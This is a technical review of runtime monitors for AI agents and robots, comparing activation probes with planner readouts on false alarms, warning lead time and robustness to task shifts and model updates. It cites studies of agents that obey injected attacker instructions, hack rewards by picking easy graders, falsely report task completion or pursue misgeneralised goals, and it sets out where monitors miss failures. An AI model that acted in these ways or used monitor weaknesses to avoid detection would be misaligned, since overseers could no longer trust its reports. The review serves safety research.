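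A probe on activations averaged over the agent's whole input had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. It raised no false alarms either, so the threshold was too high for the test cases. The other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7–20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%. Gao calculates that the probability of a rate of 18.7% or higher by chance alone is below 0.2%, so the test cases evidently differed from the 100 safe cases used for calibration.

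The AUROC of 0.922 is for individual attempts, while each of the 38 cases combines up to ten attempts, so part of the contrast comes from the change of unit. Combining attempts this way suits a system that retries its tasks, but not one that runs each task once. Gao's main probe, which reads only the last position of the input, had an AUROC of 0.803 when scored by case. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 positive cases. It had fewer, so Gao labels the evidence insufficient.

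The scoring also puts any monitor that reads the agent before it acts at a disadvantage. If two attempts have the same history up to the moment the probe reads them, they get the same score, even if random choices afterwards lead to different outcomes. In 31 cases, some attempts were safe and others unsafe. If every attempt in a case had the same score, a monitor that caught all 38 unsafe cases would also raise a false alarm in at least 31 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 41%. An operator might welcome many of those alarms, since there was a real risk that the agent would obey the attacker.

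An acceptable average false alarm rate can also hide a high rate on one kind of task. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of AgentDojo cases overall but in 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent safe task templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% budget. The audit therefore set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, which Gao did not report as a false positive rate of zero.

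Probes helped on the other two datasets. At the 5% budget, adding a probe to the text-based predictor raised the share of cases caught from 37.7% to 64.2% on Models Under Pressure and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. Some of the LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was similar without them. On Models Under Pressure, the text-based predictor used only simple features of the wording, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. Neither combined monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both budgets, but that threshold was chosen for the project, and an operator with no better monitor might accept the 72% detected on LASR.

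### What a probe can add to the input

A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about the future that the full input lacks. Gao calls this the information ceiling. If O is everything the network has received, A is its activations and Y is the event to predict, then A = f(O) for some fixed function f, and

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is the information that A adds about Y once O is known. Any prediction rule h(A) equals h(f(O)), which uses only the input. An ideal predictor with the full input would therefore do at least as well as any probe.

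This is consistent with Bush and colleagues' finding that probes on DRC's activations far outperform probes on the board. A linear probe on the board can't carry out the computation that DRC has already done. A monitor with a copy of DRC and every board DRC has processed could reproduce the activations exactly, but a probe on the activations doesn't have to repeat that computation. In Gao's timing test, saving the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a computation of about 26 milliseconds, whereas the text-based predictor for AgentDojo needed three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model.

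The ceiling applies only if O contains the entire input, including earlier observations and hidden instructions, and the computation is deterministic. A search that uses random numbers, or a written plan sampled from a language model, records the outcomes of random choices that the input doesn't determine. If the agent then acts on that plan, seeing the plan can make a forecast more accurate than the input alone allows.

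### How many false alarms are affordable

The right budget depends on what an alarm costs and what it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for a robot that stops at every alarm, resets the scene and starts again. For a perfect detector that recognises every failure at the start, the highest false positive rate worth accepting is

f* = p/(1 − p) × (saving per failure caught) / (cost per false alarm)

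where p is the share of runs that fail. In one of their two main settings, the robot failed 13.7% of runs. Stopping a failed run at once saved time worth about 0.23 resets, and a false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start the task again. The break-even rate is then about 2.9%. Across both settings, it was 2.0–3.3%.

Real monitors did much worse than that. A probe with a threshold set for 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on new tasks, and no monitor in the two main settings was clearly better than never intervening. But this calculation suits a robot whose failures only waste time, and it treats a reset as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to two resets, a detector that caught every failure could raise false alarms in more than a fifth of successful runs and still be worth using.

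### The same arithmetic for plans

MuZero searches before every move, so a monitor that checks its preferred rollout can raise a false alarm at every move. With a 5% false positive rate per search and independent errors, the monitor would raise at least one false alarm in 64% of safe 20-move levels. The errors are probably not independent, because successive searches use the same world model and cover many of the same future positions. Errors can also accumulate within a search. If the monitor tests ten predicted boards, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of showing a stuck box that won't occur, the false positive rate per search is 4.9%. A perfect simulator would remove these errors, but the monitor would still raise false alarms about moves that the agent later drops from its plan.

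A value estimate needs calibration too. The root value depends on the rewards still available and how far away they are, as well as on the chance of failure, so a value of 0.3 doesn't mean a 70% chance of failure. The action values inside the search are even less suitable for an alarm, because Schrittwieser and colleagues rescale them within each tree. An engineer could set the alarm threshold at the lowest root value recorded across at least 59 safe levels. Changing the number of simulations can shift the estimates, so she would then need to repeat this.

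No audit comparable to Gao's appears to exist for alarms based on search trees or planners' value estimates. The closest evidence comes from the bottle experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which a world model estimated the probability that a proposed pouring motion would cause a spill. To let through no more than about 12% of spills, the researchers had to reject any motion whose estimated spill probability exceeded 2% with the camera-only model, or 24% with the model that also used touch. At these thresholds, the camera-only model blocked 82% of pouring motions with an empty bottle, which could not have spilled anything, and the model that also used touch blocked 40%.

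## How early do the warnings come?

A monitor can stay within its false-alarm budget and still raise every alarm too late to prevent the harm.

Detection time is the point in an episode at which the monitor first raises an alarm. Lead time is the interval between that alarm and the harm:

lead time = time of harm − detection time

Lead time is negative if the alarm comes after the harm. A positive lead time is still useless if it is shorter than the time needed to compute the score, pass on the alarm and carry out the safe action. A program can veto a move in milliseconds, but a car that takes four seconds to stop needs more than four seconds' warning before it reaches a cliff, however fast its computer is.

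### Early alarms are easy to produce

Detection times are comparable only between monitors with the same false positive rate. A monitor that flags every episode at the first step has the best possible detection time, but its alarms carry no information.

The experiments in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* show how much the alarm policy matters. The paper presents FIPER, which computes two scores while a robot works: how unfamiliar the policy's encoding of the camera image is, and how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. The researchers required either both scores or just one to cross a threshold. They also compared thresholds set separately for each time step with stricter ones meant to limit false alarms over the whole run. These are averages over three simulated tasks and two real ones, with detection time as a fraction of the maximum episode length:

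| Scores required | Threshold set for | Mean detection time | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | each step | 0.30 | 91% | 35% |
| Both | the whole run | 0.47 | 72% | 16% |
| Either | the whole run | 0.08 | 98% | 82% |
| Either | each step | 0.02 | 100% | 95% |

The paper's main result for FIPER, a detection time of 0.30, comes from the first row, where more than a third of successful runs set off an alarm. The stricter thresholds cut false alarms by about half, but the alarms came later and FIPER missed 28% of failures instead of 9%.

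Average detection times also depend on how researchers treat the failures a monitor misses. FIPER's average leaves them out, so a monitor that catches only a few obvious failures can look fast. *SAFE* (2025), the paper behind the activation classifiers that Liu and colleagues compared with ReAP, counts a missed failure as detected at the very end. The two papers' detection times are therefore not comparable.

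FIPER proposes scoring monitors on both speed and accuracy by averaging the share of successful runs without an alarm and the share of failures caught, with later catches counting for less. A monitor scores 0.5 if it flags every run immediately, or if it waits until the end of each run and is then always right. FIPER scored 0.65, and the best earlier method scored 0.60. The formula fixes the trade-off between speed and false alarms, but an operator whose robot works next to people may give speed more weight.

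### Noticing a failure that has already begun

Some runtime monitors don't try to give advance warning. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) state in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* that their monitor, Sentinel, detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

Sentinel monitors robots that generate a chunk of h actions, carry out the first k, and then generate a new chunk. Two successive chunks overlap for h − k steps, and Sentinel measures how much the policy's choice of actions for those steps has changed. It adds up these changes over the episode and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right will soon trigger the alarm. Because this check misses robots that consistently do the wrong thing, Sentinel also has a vision-language model (GPT-4o in the real-robot test) judge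 from video whether the task is progressing.

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on 20 runs of a real robot pushing a chair, half of which failed. The consistency measure caught eight of the ten failures, after 9.83 seconds on average. GPT-4o caught nine, after 12.89 seconds. Together they caught all ten, after 9.60 seconds, with one false alarm.

These times apparently leave out the wait for GPT-4o's answer, which averaged 14.0 seconds. With that wait, an alarm from the video check would arrive after about 27 seconds. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they use the video check for robots that have stalled or drifted off course, and these failures rarely need an immediate response.

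Adding up a score over the whole episode also delays alarms. In the FIPER experiments, running totals flagged failed runs late, mainly because they last longer and so build up higher totals. Totals over a recent window gave earlier alarms but more false ones.

The SAFE experiments come closer to measuring lead time. People watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over from the robot. For two policies, the classifier often raised its alarm before that point. With one of them, π₀-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step of a simulated task.

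That is a very long lead time, but the threshold was meant to allow false alarms in up to 15% of successful runs, and the actual rate in this simulator was higher. An alarm after one time step also can't be based on much of the robot's behaviour. The classifier may have recognised a task or starting position that this policy usually gets wrong, since π₀-FAST failed about 40% of its runs there. Such a warning could help an operator decide whether to let the robot start, but it doesn't indicate when something will go wrong.

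Part of the measured lead time also comes from how people marked the failures. If a robot froze, they waited a few seconds before marking the run as failed, in case it recovered. If a robot seemed to be doing well but ran out of time, they marked the failure at the end of the run. In the real-robot failures that *SAFE* illustrates, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper.

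### A probe that measures progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built a probe that needs no examples of failure. It reads the activations of π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm, and estimates how much of the task remains. In a successful run of T steps, the label at step t is

1 − t/T

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A program can compute these labels automatically, and the probe is an ordinary linear regression on them.

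While the robot works, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that would remain in a successful run of average length μ:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

If the robot falls behind schedule, the score rises, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold δ. The monitor ignores robots that are ahead of schedule.

This formula builds a delay into the alarm. Suppose a task normally takes 200 steps, the threshold is 0.2, and the robot freezes at step 80, when 60% of the task remains. The probe's estimate stays at 0.6 while the expected share keeps falling, and the gap reaches 0.2 at step 120, a delay of δμ, or 40 steps. The monitor also can't raise an alarm in the first 40 steps of any run unless the probe estimates that more than 100% of the task remains. A lower threshold would shorten both delays, but more of the slow successful runs would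 then trigger the alarm.

For the simulated test, Bhardwaj and colleagues used 300 successful demonstrations of six manipulation tasks. They fitted the probe on 80% of these and used the rest to set the threshold. They then tested the probe on 600 new runs, 100 per task, half of which failed. The four middle columns of the table give the share of failures each monitor had caught by each point in the episode, at a false positive rate of 5%. The last column gives the mean detection time as a fraction of the episode.

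| Monitor | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Robometer | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

SAFE has two classifiers: SAFE-LSTM, which has a memory of earlier activations, and SAFE-MLP, which scores each time step separately and adds up the scores. Robometer is an external vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from images.

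The progress probe caught no failures in the first quarter of the episode, as expected from its formula, and fewer than one in five by the halfway point. SAFE-LSTM was earlier at every point and caught more failures overall, but it had also trained on 300 failed runs. SAFE-MLP caught the most failures by the end but was the slowest, so an operator who compared only total catches would choose the monitor that leaves the least time to respond.

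The mean detection times again leave out missed failures. Without fine-tuning, Robometer caught half as many failures as the probe, and its mean detection time was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the probe. If the thresholds behind the two sets of figures are the same, counting each miss as a detection at the end widens the gap, to 0.89 for Robometer and 0.74 for the probe.

None of these figures gives a lead time. If an alarm comes 60% of the way through an episode and the robot drops a cup at 90%, the operator has 30% of the episode to respond, but if the robot drops the cup at 50%, the alarm is late. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the time of each failure by hand, but they used these marks to test whether the monitor could distinguish the time steps after a failure from all the others. A monitor does better on that test if it notices a failure that has already happened, and worse if its score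 rises beforehand. They could have used the same marks to calculate the lead time, by subtracting each detection time from the time of failure.

Some of the alarms may also depend more on elapsed time than on the activations. After 240 steps of a task that normally takes 200, the expected share is −0.2, so the score reaches the threshold even if the probe estimates that the task is finished. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues showed how well elapsed time alone can separate failed runs from successful ones, but the comparison here doesn't include a monitor that only counts steps.

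The probe's clearest advantage is its speed. It computes a score in 0.026 milliseconds, because the policy has already computed the activations, whereas Robometer takes about 550 milliseconds. A robot that acts ten times a second would take five or six actions in that time. But the fine-tuned Robometer detected failures slightly earlier than the probe on average, so fast computation doesn't guarantee an early warning. Most of the delay before a warning in these tests came from waiting for signs of failure to appear.

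Some failures may give no such signs. One task in further tests on a real arm was to pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. The probe's AUROC for telling failed time steps from the rest was only 0.26 on this task, well below chance, compared with 0.87 for stacking blocks. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance during normal movements, and that a small spill barely changes the activations. A robot can also spill beans while it is exactly on schedule.

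### How far ahead a planner can warn

A planner can show a harm before anything has gone wrong, but only if the harm falls within its plan. Suppose the plan has n steps of duration Δ, and the search takes time c. A harm at the last step is nΔ away when the search begins, and the alarm can't come until the search ends, so

lead time ≤ nΔ − c

At ten steps a second, a five-step plan covers half a second. If the search takes 0.1 seconds, at most 0.4 seconds of warning remain.

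In Sokoban the game waits for the agent, so search time doesn't matter and lead time is measured in moves. The five-move forecasts that Chung and colleagues tested could give at most five moves' notice. Search time does matter for a warehouse robot, because people and other machines keep moving while it plans.

The maximum lead time is shorter for a robot that carries out several actions before planning again. Suppose it plans 16 steps at 10 Hz and carries out eight of them. A collision at step 17 lies just beyond the first plan, so it cannot appear until the second plan, which the robot makes after step 8. The lead time is then at most 0.9 seconds instead of 1.6. If the alarm went off only when a harm appeared in two successive plans, the lead time would fall by another eight steps, to 0.1 seconds.

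Longer plans increase the maximum lead time, but they usually take longer to compute, and their later steps are less reliable. The usable lead time may therefore be much shorter than the plan, because warnings based on the later steps could cause too many false alarms.

MuZero's value estimate also covers rewards beyond the end of the plan, so it can fall while a harm is still too far ahead to appear in the plan, but it doesn't show when the harm will happen.

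Probes aren't limited by a fixed planning horizon. Some of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found in DRC represent box pushes up to about fifty moves ahead, which is further than most of the planners discussed here plan. However, the arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded don't show when a push will happen. An explicit plan gives less notice but shows the step at which the harm would occur.

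None of these studies measures detection times for both a probe and a planner's readout on the same agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues come closest, because they ran monitors of π₀.₅'s activations alongside monitors of its proposed actions, including Sentinel's consistency measure. But they published detection times only for the monitors in the table above. The proposed action chunks also differ from an explicit planner's output because they don't include predicted consequences.

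An engineer could compare the two monitors directly on MuZero playing Sokoban. She could fit a probe to the activations of MuZero's networks, write a second monitor that checks the preferred rollout for stuck boxes, and set each threshold so that the monitor raises an alarm on 5% of safe levels. For each failed level, she would record the move at which each monitor first raised an alarm and the move at which a box got stuck. The share of failures with at least one, five or ten moves' notice would be more useful than the average notice, because one very early alarm can raise the average even when several others come late.

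### An accurate warning can make an agent worse

*PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a language-model agent's actions and their results, along with any other events in the run so far, and estimates whether the run will fail. The researchers varied the warning horizon, or how far ahead of a failure the monitor should respond. Across 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, PrefixGuard ranked runs better than every alternative they tried, including a language model acting as judge, but warning earlier meant catching a smaller share of failures. Gao cites the paper as evidence that a monitor may rank runs well and still give no first alert that an operator can act on at a low false-alarm rate. The paper leaves open whether acting on the monitor's findings would improve the agents' results.

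Acting on an accurate prediction can do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, let a language-model critic interrupt agents when it predicted failure. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, yet its interventions cut one model's success rate by 26 percentage points and left another's almost unchanged. An intervention can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also disrupt one that was going to succeed. One can write the overall change in the success rate as

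p · c · r − (1 − p) · f · d

Here p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, c is the share of those runs in which the critic intervenes, and r is the chance that intervening rescues the run. Among runs that would succeed without intervention, f is the share in which the critic intervenes, and d is the chance that intervening makes the run fail.

Suppose c = 0.8, r = 0.25, f = 0.2 and d = 0.5. If the agent fails 10% of its tasks, the critic rescues 2% of all runs and ruins 9%, so the success rate falls by seven percentage points. If the agent fails 60% of its tasks, the critic rescues 12% of all runs and ruins 4%, so the success rate rises by eight points. With these numbers, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than a third of its tasks.

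The results of Vasudev and colleagues follow this pattern. On tasks where the agents usually succeeded, interventions lowered the success rate by 0 to 26 points. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, where failures were common, they raised it by 2.8 points. The researchers recommend that operators run a 50-task pilot to estimate whether interventions will help before switching them on. Operators can't estimate this from AUROC, because it doesn't measure r or d.

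Raising alarms earlier gives the agent more time to recover, so r should rise. But it also gives the monitor less of the run to analyze, so f will probably rise too if the detection rate stays the same.

The type of response also matters. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict when a language-model agent would falsely report that it had completed a task. When the probe's score passed 0.5, the system asked the agent to check its progress against the record of its actions. It ran the same kind of check on the final report. Averaged over two models and three prompt styles, the share of false reports fell from 56.9% to 16.3%. The abstract gives the reduction as 40.6%, which is the difference in percentage points; the relative reduction is about 71%.

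The warnings during the run seem to have helped reduce false reports. For one model, Gemma 3, false reports rose from 17.2% to 30.7% when Xu and colleagues kept only the final check and removed the earlier ones. The probe's average score was already higher in dishonest runs than in honest ones before the agent wrote its report, but they give no detection times at a fixed false positive rate.

Asking an agent to check the record probably harms a good run less than many other interventions do, and an agent that has failed can always correct its report by admitting the failure. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depended on the probe, because no group of agents received the same requests at random moments or at every step.

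## Do the warnings hold up in conditions the monitor was not built on?

Most of the tests described so far used conditions much like those the monitor was built on. For example, a probe fitted to an agent's play in some Sokoban levels was tested on the same agent in other levels from the same source. In use, conditions can differ from those the monitor was built on, which is known as distribution shift. Even a modest shift can raise the false alarm rate. Gao found that thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave nearly twice that rate on AgentDojo.

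Probes and plan readouts respond differently to each of four problems. The agent may meet a new situation, such as a wet warehouse floor, or it may get a new task. Its developers may update it, so that the monitor reads a different network from the one it was built for. The agent may also have learned the wrong goal in training, which nobody notices until conditions change.

### New situations and the limits of replanning

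An explicit planner can adapt to a new situation because it searches again before every move. If somebody leaves a crate in an aisle, the next search starts from an observation that includes the crate, so its rollouts can go around it. An implicit planner can adapt too, as Bush and colleagues saw when DRC's arrows changed to avoid a new wall.

But a new search corrects only the starting point. Suppose the planner learned its world model on a dry floor, where a pushed box moves one square. The floor is now wet, so a pushed box slides until it hits something. After each push, the planner observes where the box ended up, but its next plan still assumes a push moves a box one square. A monitor that checks the plan for boxes in corners may not find one until a box is already in a corner. New situations can also call for unusual moves, for which MuZero's predictions were worst even in familiar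 conditions.

A probe's score, w · z + b, is a weighted sum, so the probe gives a score for any activations. The score doesn't indicate whether those activations resemble the data the probe was fitted on.

When a plan goes wrong, an operator needs to know whether the world model mispredicted or the planner chose badly, because the remedies differ. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that watching the agent can't always settle this. They split the lost return into two parts:

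R = A + W

R, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, consists of A, the part that would remain if the same planner had a perfect world model, and W, the effect of the model's errors. The researchers construct pairs of worlds that produce identical records of the agent's behaviour. In one world the planner causes the whole loss, and in the other the model does. The worlds differ only in what would have followed an action the agent never took, so no number of recorded episodes can distinguish them better than chance. In 400 simulated pairs, attribution was correct 50.25% of the time from the records alone and 100% of the time once the researchers had collected evidence about the untried action.

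Their remedy is to certify the world model for one decision at a time. The agent has a reference action that it takes by default, and it switches to the world model's proposal only if

S − B − ξ > 0

S is the predicted advantage of the proposal, B is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and ξ allows for error in estimating S. If S = 0.10 for pushing left, with B = 0.06 and ξ = 0.02, the agent pushes left. If an engineer tests the model on the wet floor and finds that B is now 0.20, the agent keeps to its reference action.

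In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, this rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. A calibrated version of the rule also helped a language-model agent based on Llama 3.1 8B on a function-calling benchmark. The agent succeeded on 69% of tasks without a world model, 23% when it always used one, and 78% with the calibrated rule.

However, certifying an advantage half as large takes about four times as many observations, and the worst-case bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps left. With ten steps left, rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a model whose transition probabilities are off by up to 0.01, B comes to 0.9. B also doesn't rise automatically when the floor gets wet. One version of the method estimates B from past requests, which helps only if new requests come from the same population. Another version needs fresh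 samples of every action in every state.

Checking that the model's overall prediction error is low can't replace these tests, because the model may still rank actions wrongly. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) took recorded actions from four simulated environments and searched for nearby actions that the model rated as a better match for the recorded outcome than the action that had produced it. When they carried out these alternatives, the results were farther from that outcome. A planner aiming for that outcome would therefore have preferred the worse action, even in familiar conditions.

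Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that an ordinary latent safety filter can confidently classify a risky situation as safe because its world model was not trained on anything like it. Their filter also tracks the model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and steers the robot away from both known failures and situations where the uncertainty of the model's predictions exceeds a calibrated threshold. They report that it worked in simulation and on a real robot arm.

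Such a filter could respond to a wet floor even if nobody had labelled a sliding box as a failure. But if wet and dry floors have the same latent state, the model will be equally confident about both and the filter won't respond. The filter will also steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations that are harmless, and a robot with a new task may meet many of those.

### A task the monitor has not seen

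Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how well monitors of the robot policy π₀.₅ carry over to new tasks. They built each monitor on three of six simulated tasks, tested it on the other three, and repeated this for all 20 ways of dividing the tasks. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed episodes from successful ones.

| Monitor | Reads | Built on all six tasks | Tested on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
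| Progress probe | activations | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE-MLP | activations | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| SAFE-LSTM | activations | 0.923 | 0.859 |
| FAIL-Detect | activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FAIL-Detect | camera images | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| FIPER's action score | proposed actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |

FAIL-Detect had access to the same activations as the progress probe, so its drop in performance on new tasks comes from how it uses them. It learns what successful runs look like and flags anything that doesn't fit, but on a new task even successful runs don't fit. The progress probe estimates the share of the task remaining, which means much the same thing in any task. FIPER's action score is based on the policy's uncertainty, which may also depend little on the task. There is no obvious reason for a monitor to work better on new tasks, so FIPER's apparent improvement probably comes from scoring it on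 different groups of tasks.

These tasks were new to the monitors but not to the robot's model, π₀.₅, which the researchers had fine-tuned on demonstrations of them. Its activations may track progress less well on tasks it wasn't trained on. The progress monitor also needs the average length of a successful run, which nobody knows for a new task. AUROC doesn't measure whether a threshold carries over to new tasks, and in the study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues the threshold did not.

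Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm, with six tasks and 120 episodes, half of which were failures. Here they scored individual time steps. On unseen tasks, the progress probe had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect on activations, 0.60 for SAFE-MLP and 0.51 for SAFE-LSTM.

This ranking is tentative because each task had only ten failed episodes. The probe's AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.26 with that task in its training data and 0.84 without it, while its average on the other five tasks hardly changed (0.81 and 0.80). Leaving a task out of the training data shouldn't turn a worse-than-chance monitor into a good one, so this result is another reason for caution.

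No comparable test of a planner's readout seems to exist. The result would probably depend on what the planner learned from the old task's reward. In LeCun's design, an engineer can replace the task cost and keep the world model and the guardrails, so a check for stuck boxes should still work on a new task. MuZero's policy prior and value estimates are specific to the old reward, and its world model may have left out things that matter only for the new task.

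### After an update to the agent

Developers often update a network while leaving its monitor unchanged. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two language models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the new activations. Quantisation, which stores a network's weights with less precision to save memory, did little harm, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) lowered it that much in 43–54%. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of probes for private information but only 8% of those for refusals.

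The updated activations usually still contained the information. When Duan fitted new probes to them in a sample of cases, the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had changed how the network encoded the property, so the old weights w no longer matched the new encoding.

A probe can also keep its AUROC but raise many more false alarms at its old threshold. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of harmless requests. If the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, the threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Suppose an update then raises every score, harmless or harmful, by 1.3 of these standard deviations. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC does too. But the threshold is now 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean for harmless requests, and about 15% of them exceed it.

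In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to publicly released language models, then applied each probe, with its threshold unchanged, to a later version of the same model. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests. In the test that updated Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to version 0.2, false alarms fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful requests caught also fell, from 74% to 37%.

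By Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, none of these 18 probes had gone stale. A better check is to run stored harmless requests through the updated model and compare the mean and spread of their scores with their scores from the old model. When Shire and Kim tried this across many layers, it flagged 92% of the cases where the false positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. It also cleared 90% of the other cases.

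The repairs also differ in what they restore. Duan used unlabelled text to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and reports that it repaired all 111 probes that needed it in a targeted test. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70, even if its false positive rate was still off. When Shire and Kim tried a similar map with one common fitting method, false positive rates missed their target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 harmless requests brought the average false positive rate back to within 4% of its target in the nine tests on their first group of updates. An engineer should therefore reset the threshold after an update even if she has realigned the activations. She also needs labelled harmful examples to find out how many harmful requests the monitor still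 catches.

A plan readout can be easier to maintain than a probe. If a planner's predicted states are exact board positions, a program that checks for boxes in corners works just as well after an update. If they are latent states, retraining the world model can change what the numbers mean, and an engineer has to recheck the learned predicate as she would a probe. She should also recheck any threshold on the value estimate.

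### When the same score means a different risk

Even an accurate reading of an agent's internal state may not indicate how it will behave. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. They built a monitor that could distinguish the activations of a language model trained on reward-hacking examples from those of one trained on harmless examples. They applied it to agents in a version of ALFWorld with added actions, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming success.

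The agent trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.966 out of 1, but its reported rate of exploitative actions was only 1.9% of steps. An agent trained on a mixture of harmless and reward-hacking examples scored 0.894 and had a reported rate of 45%. An agent trained on another mixture had the lowest score, 0.283, and a reported rate of 4.9%. The true rates are probably half of these, because each reported rate is the sum of two categories with identical rates, and the paper's count of exploitative next actions fits the halved rates. Halving all the rates doesn't change the comparison.

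Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score describes a tendency, which leads to an exploit only if the situation allows one. But their main comparison is between differently trained agents, so it is stronger evidence against reusing a threshold across agents than across situations. They also tested whether context, such as the previous action and the step number, improves predictions for the next step. For undesirable actions in general, adding context and further internal signals raised AUROC from 0.565 to 0.667. For explicit exploits, these additions did not improve AUROC (0.769 with the activation scores alone and 0.756 with everything).

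The monitor had to score agents it wasn't trained on, which is one form of off-policy data, meaning data that a different policy produced. The progress probe passed a milder test, in which Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted it to demonstrations and then used it on the robot's own runs. Neither experiment isolates the effect of off-policy data. In *That's Not Natural*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) directly test how off-policy training data affects how well probes on language models generalise.

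### An agent that has learned the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended.

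Training hadn't distinguished between "get the coin" and "go right", because both earned the same reward in every level. Success rates can also hide the mistake, since an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50%).

None of the agents in these experiments was an explicit planner. But a planner that learned its world model in the same levels would probably predict a reward at the right-hand end, with or without a coin there. In its preferred rollout, the agent would jump over the coin and run to the wall, and the value estimate would stay high throughout. The plan would correctly show where the agent was going, but not that the goal was wrong. Someone who knew the intended goal might spot the mistake if the predicted images included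 the coin. An automatic monitor would need a rule such as "the plan must reach the coin", and every plan in the training levels would have satisfied it.

The value estimate may not reveal the agent's goal either. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their network that chose actions and the part that estimated value had learned different substitutes for the coin. A planner can't mislearn a goal that an engineer writes into it by hand, as LeCun proposes, but the engineer may write the wrong goal.

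A probe for the agent's goal has the same problem as the agent's training. In the original levels, "heading for the coin" and "heading for the right-hand end" give every step the same label, so an engineer can't tell which one her probe detects. To find out, she needs levels with the coin elsewhere, and adding those to the agent's training data would largely fix the agent. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

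The difficult cases are those where nobody thinks of the alternative goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Few engineers would have thought to label whether the agent was following colour or shape.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), two methods for detecting unusual situations without knowing the agent's goal worked at best about as well as asking for help at random moments. The first had a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was uncertain which action to take. The agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. The second, an anomaly detector on the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, did better, but its requests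 had no connection with the coin.

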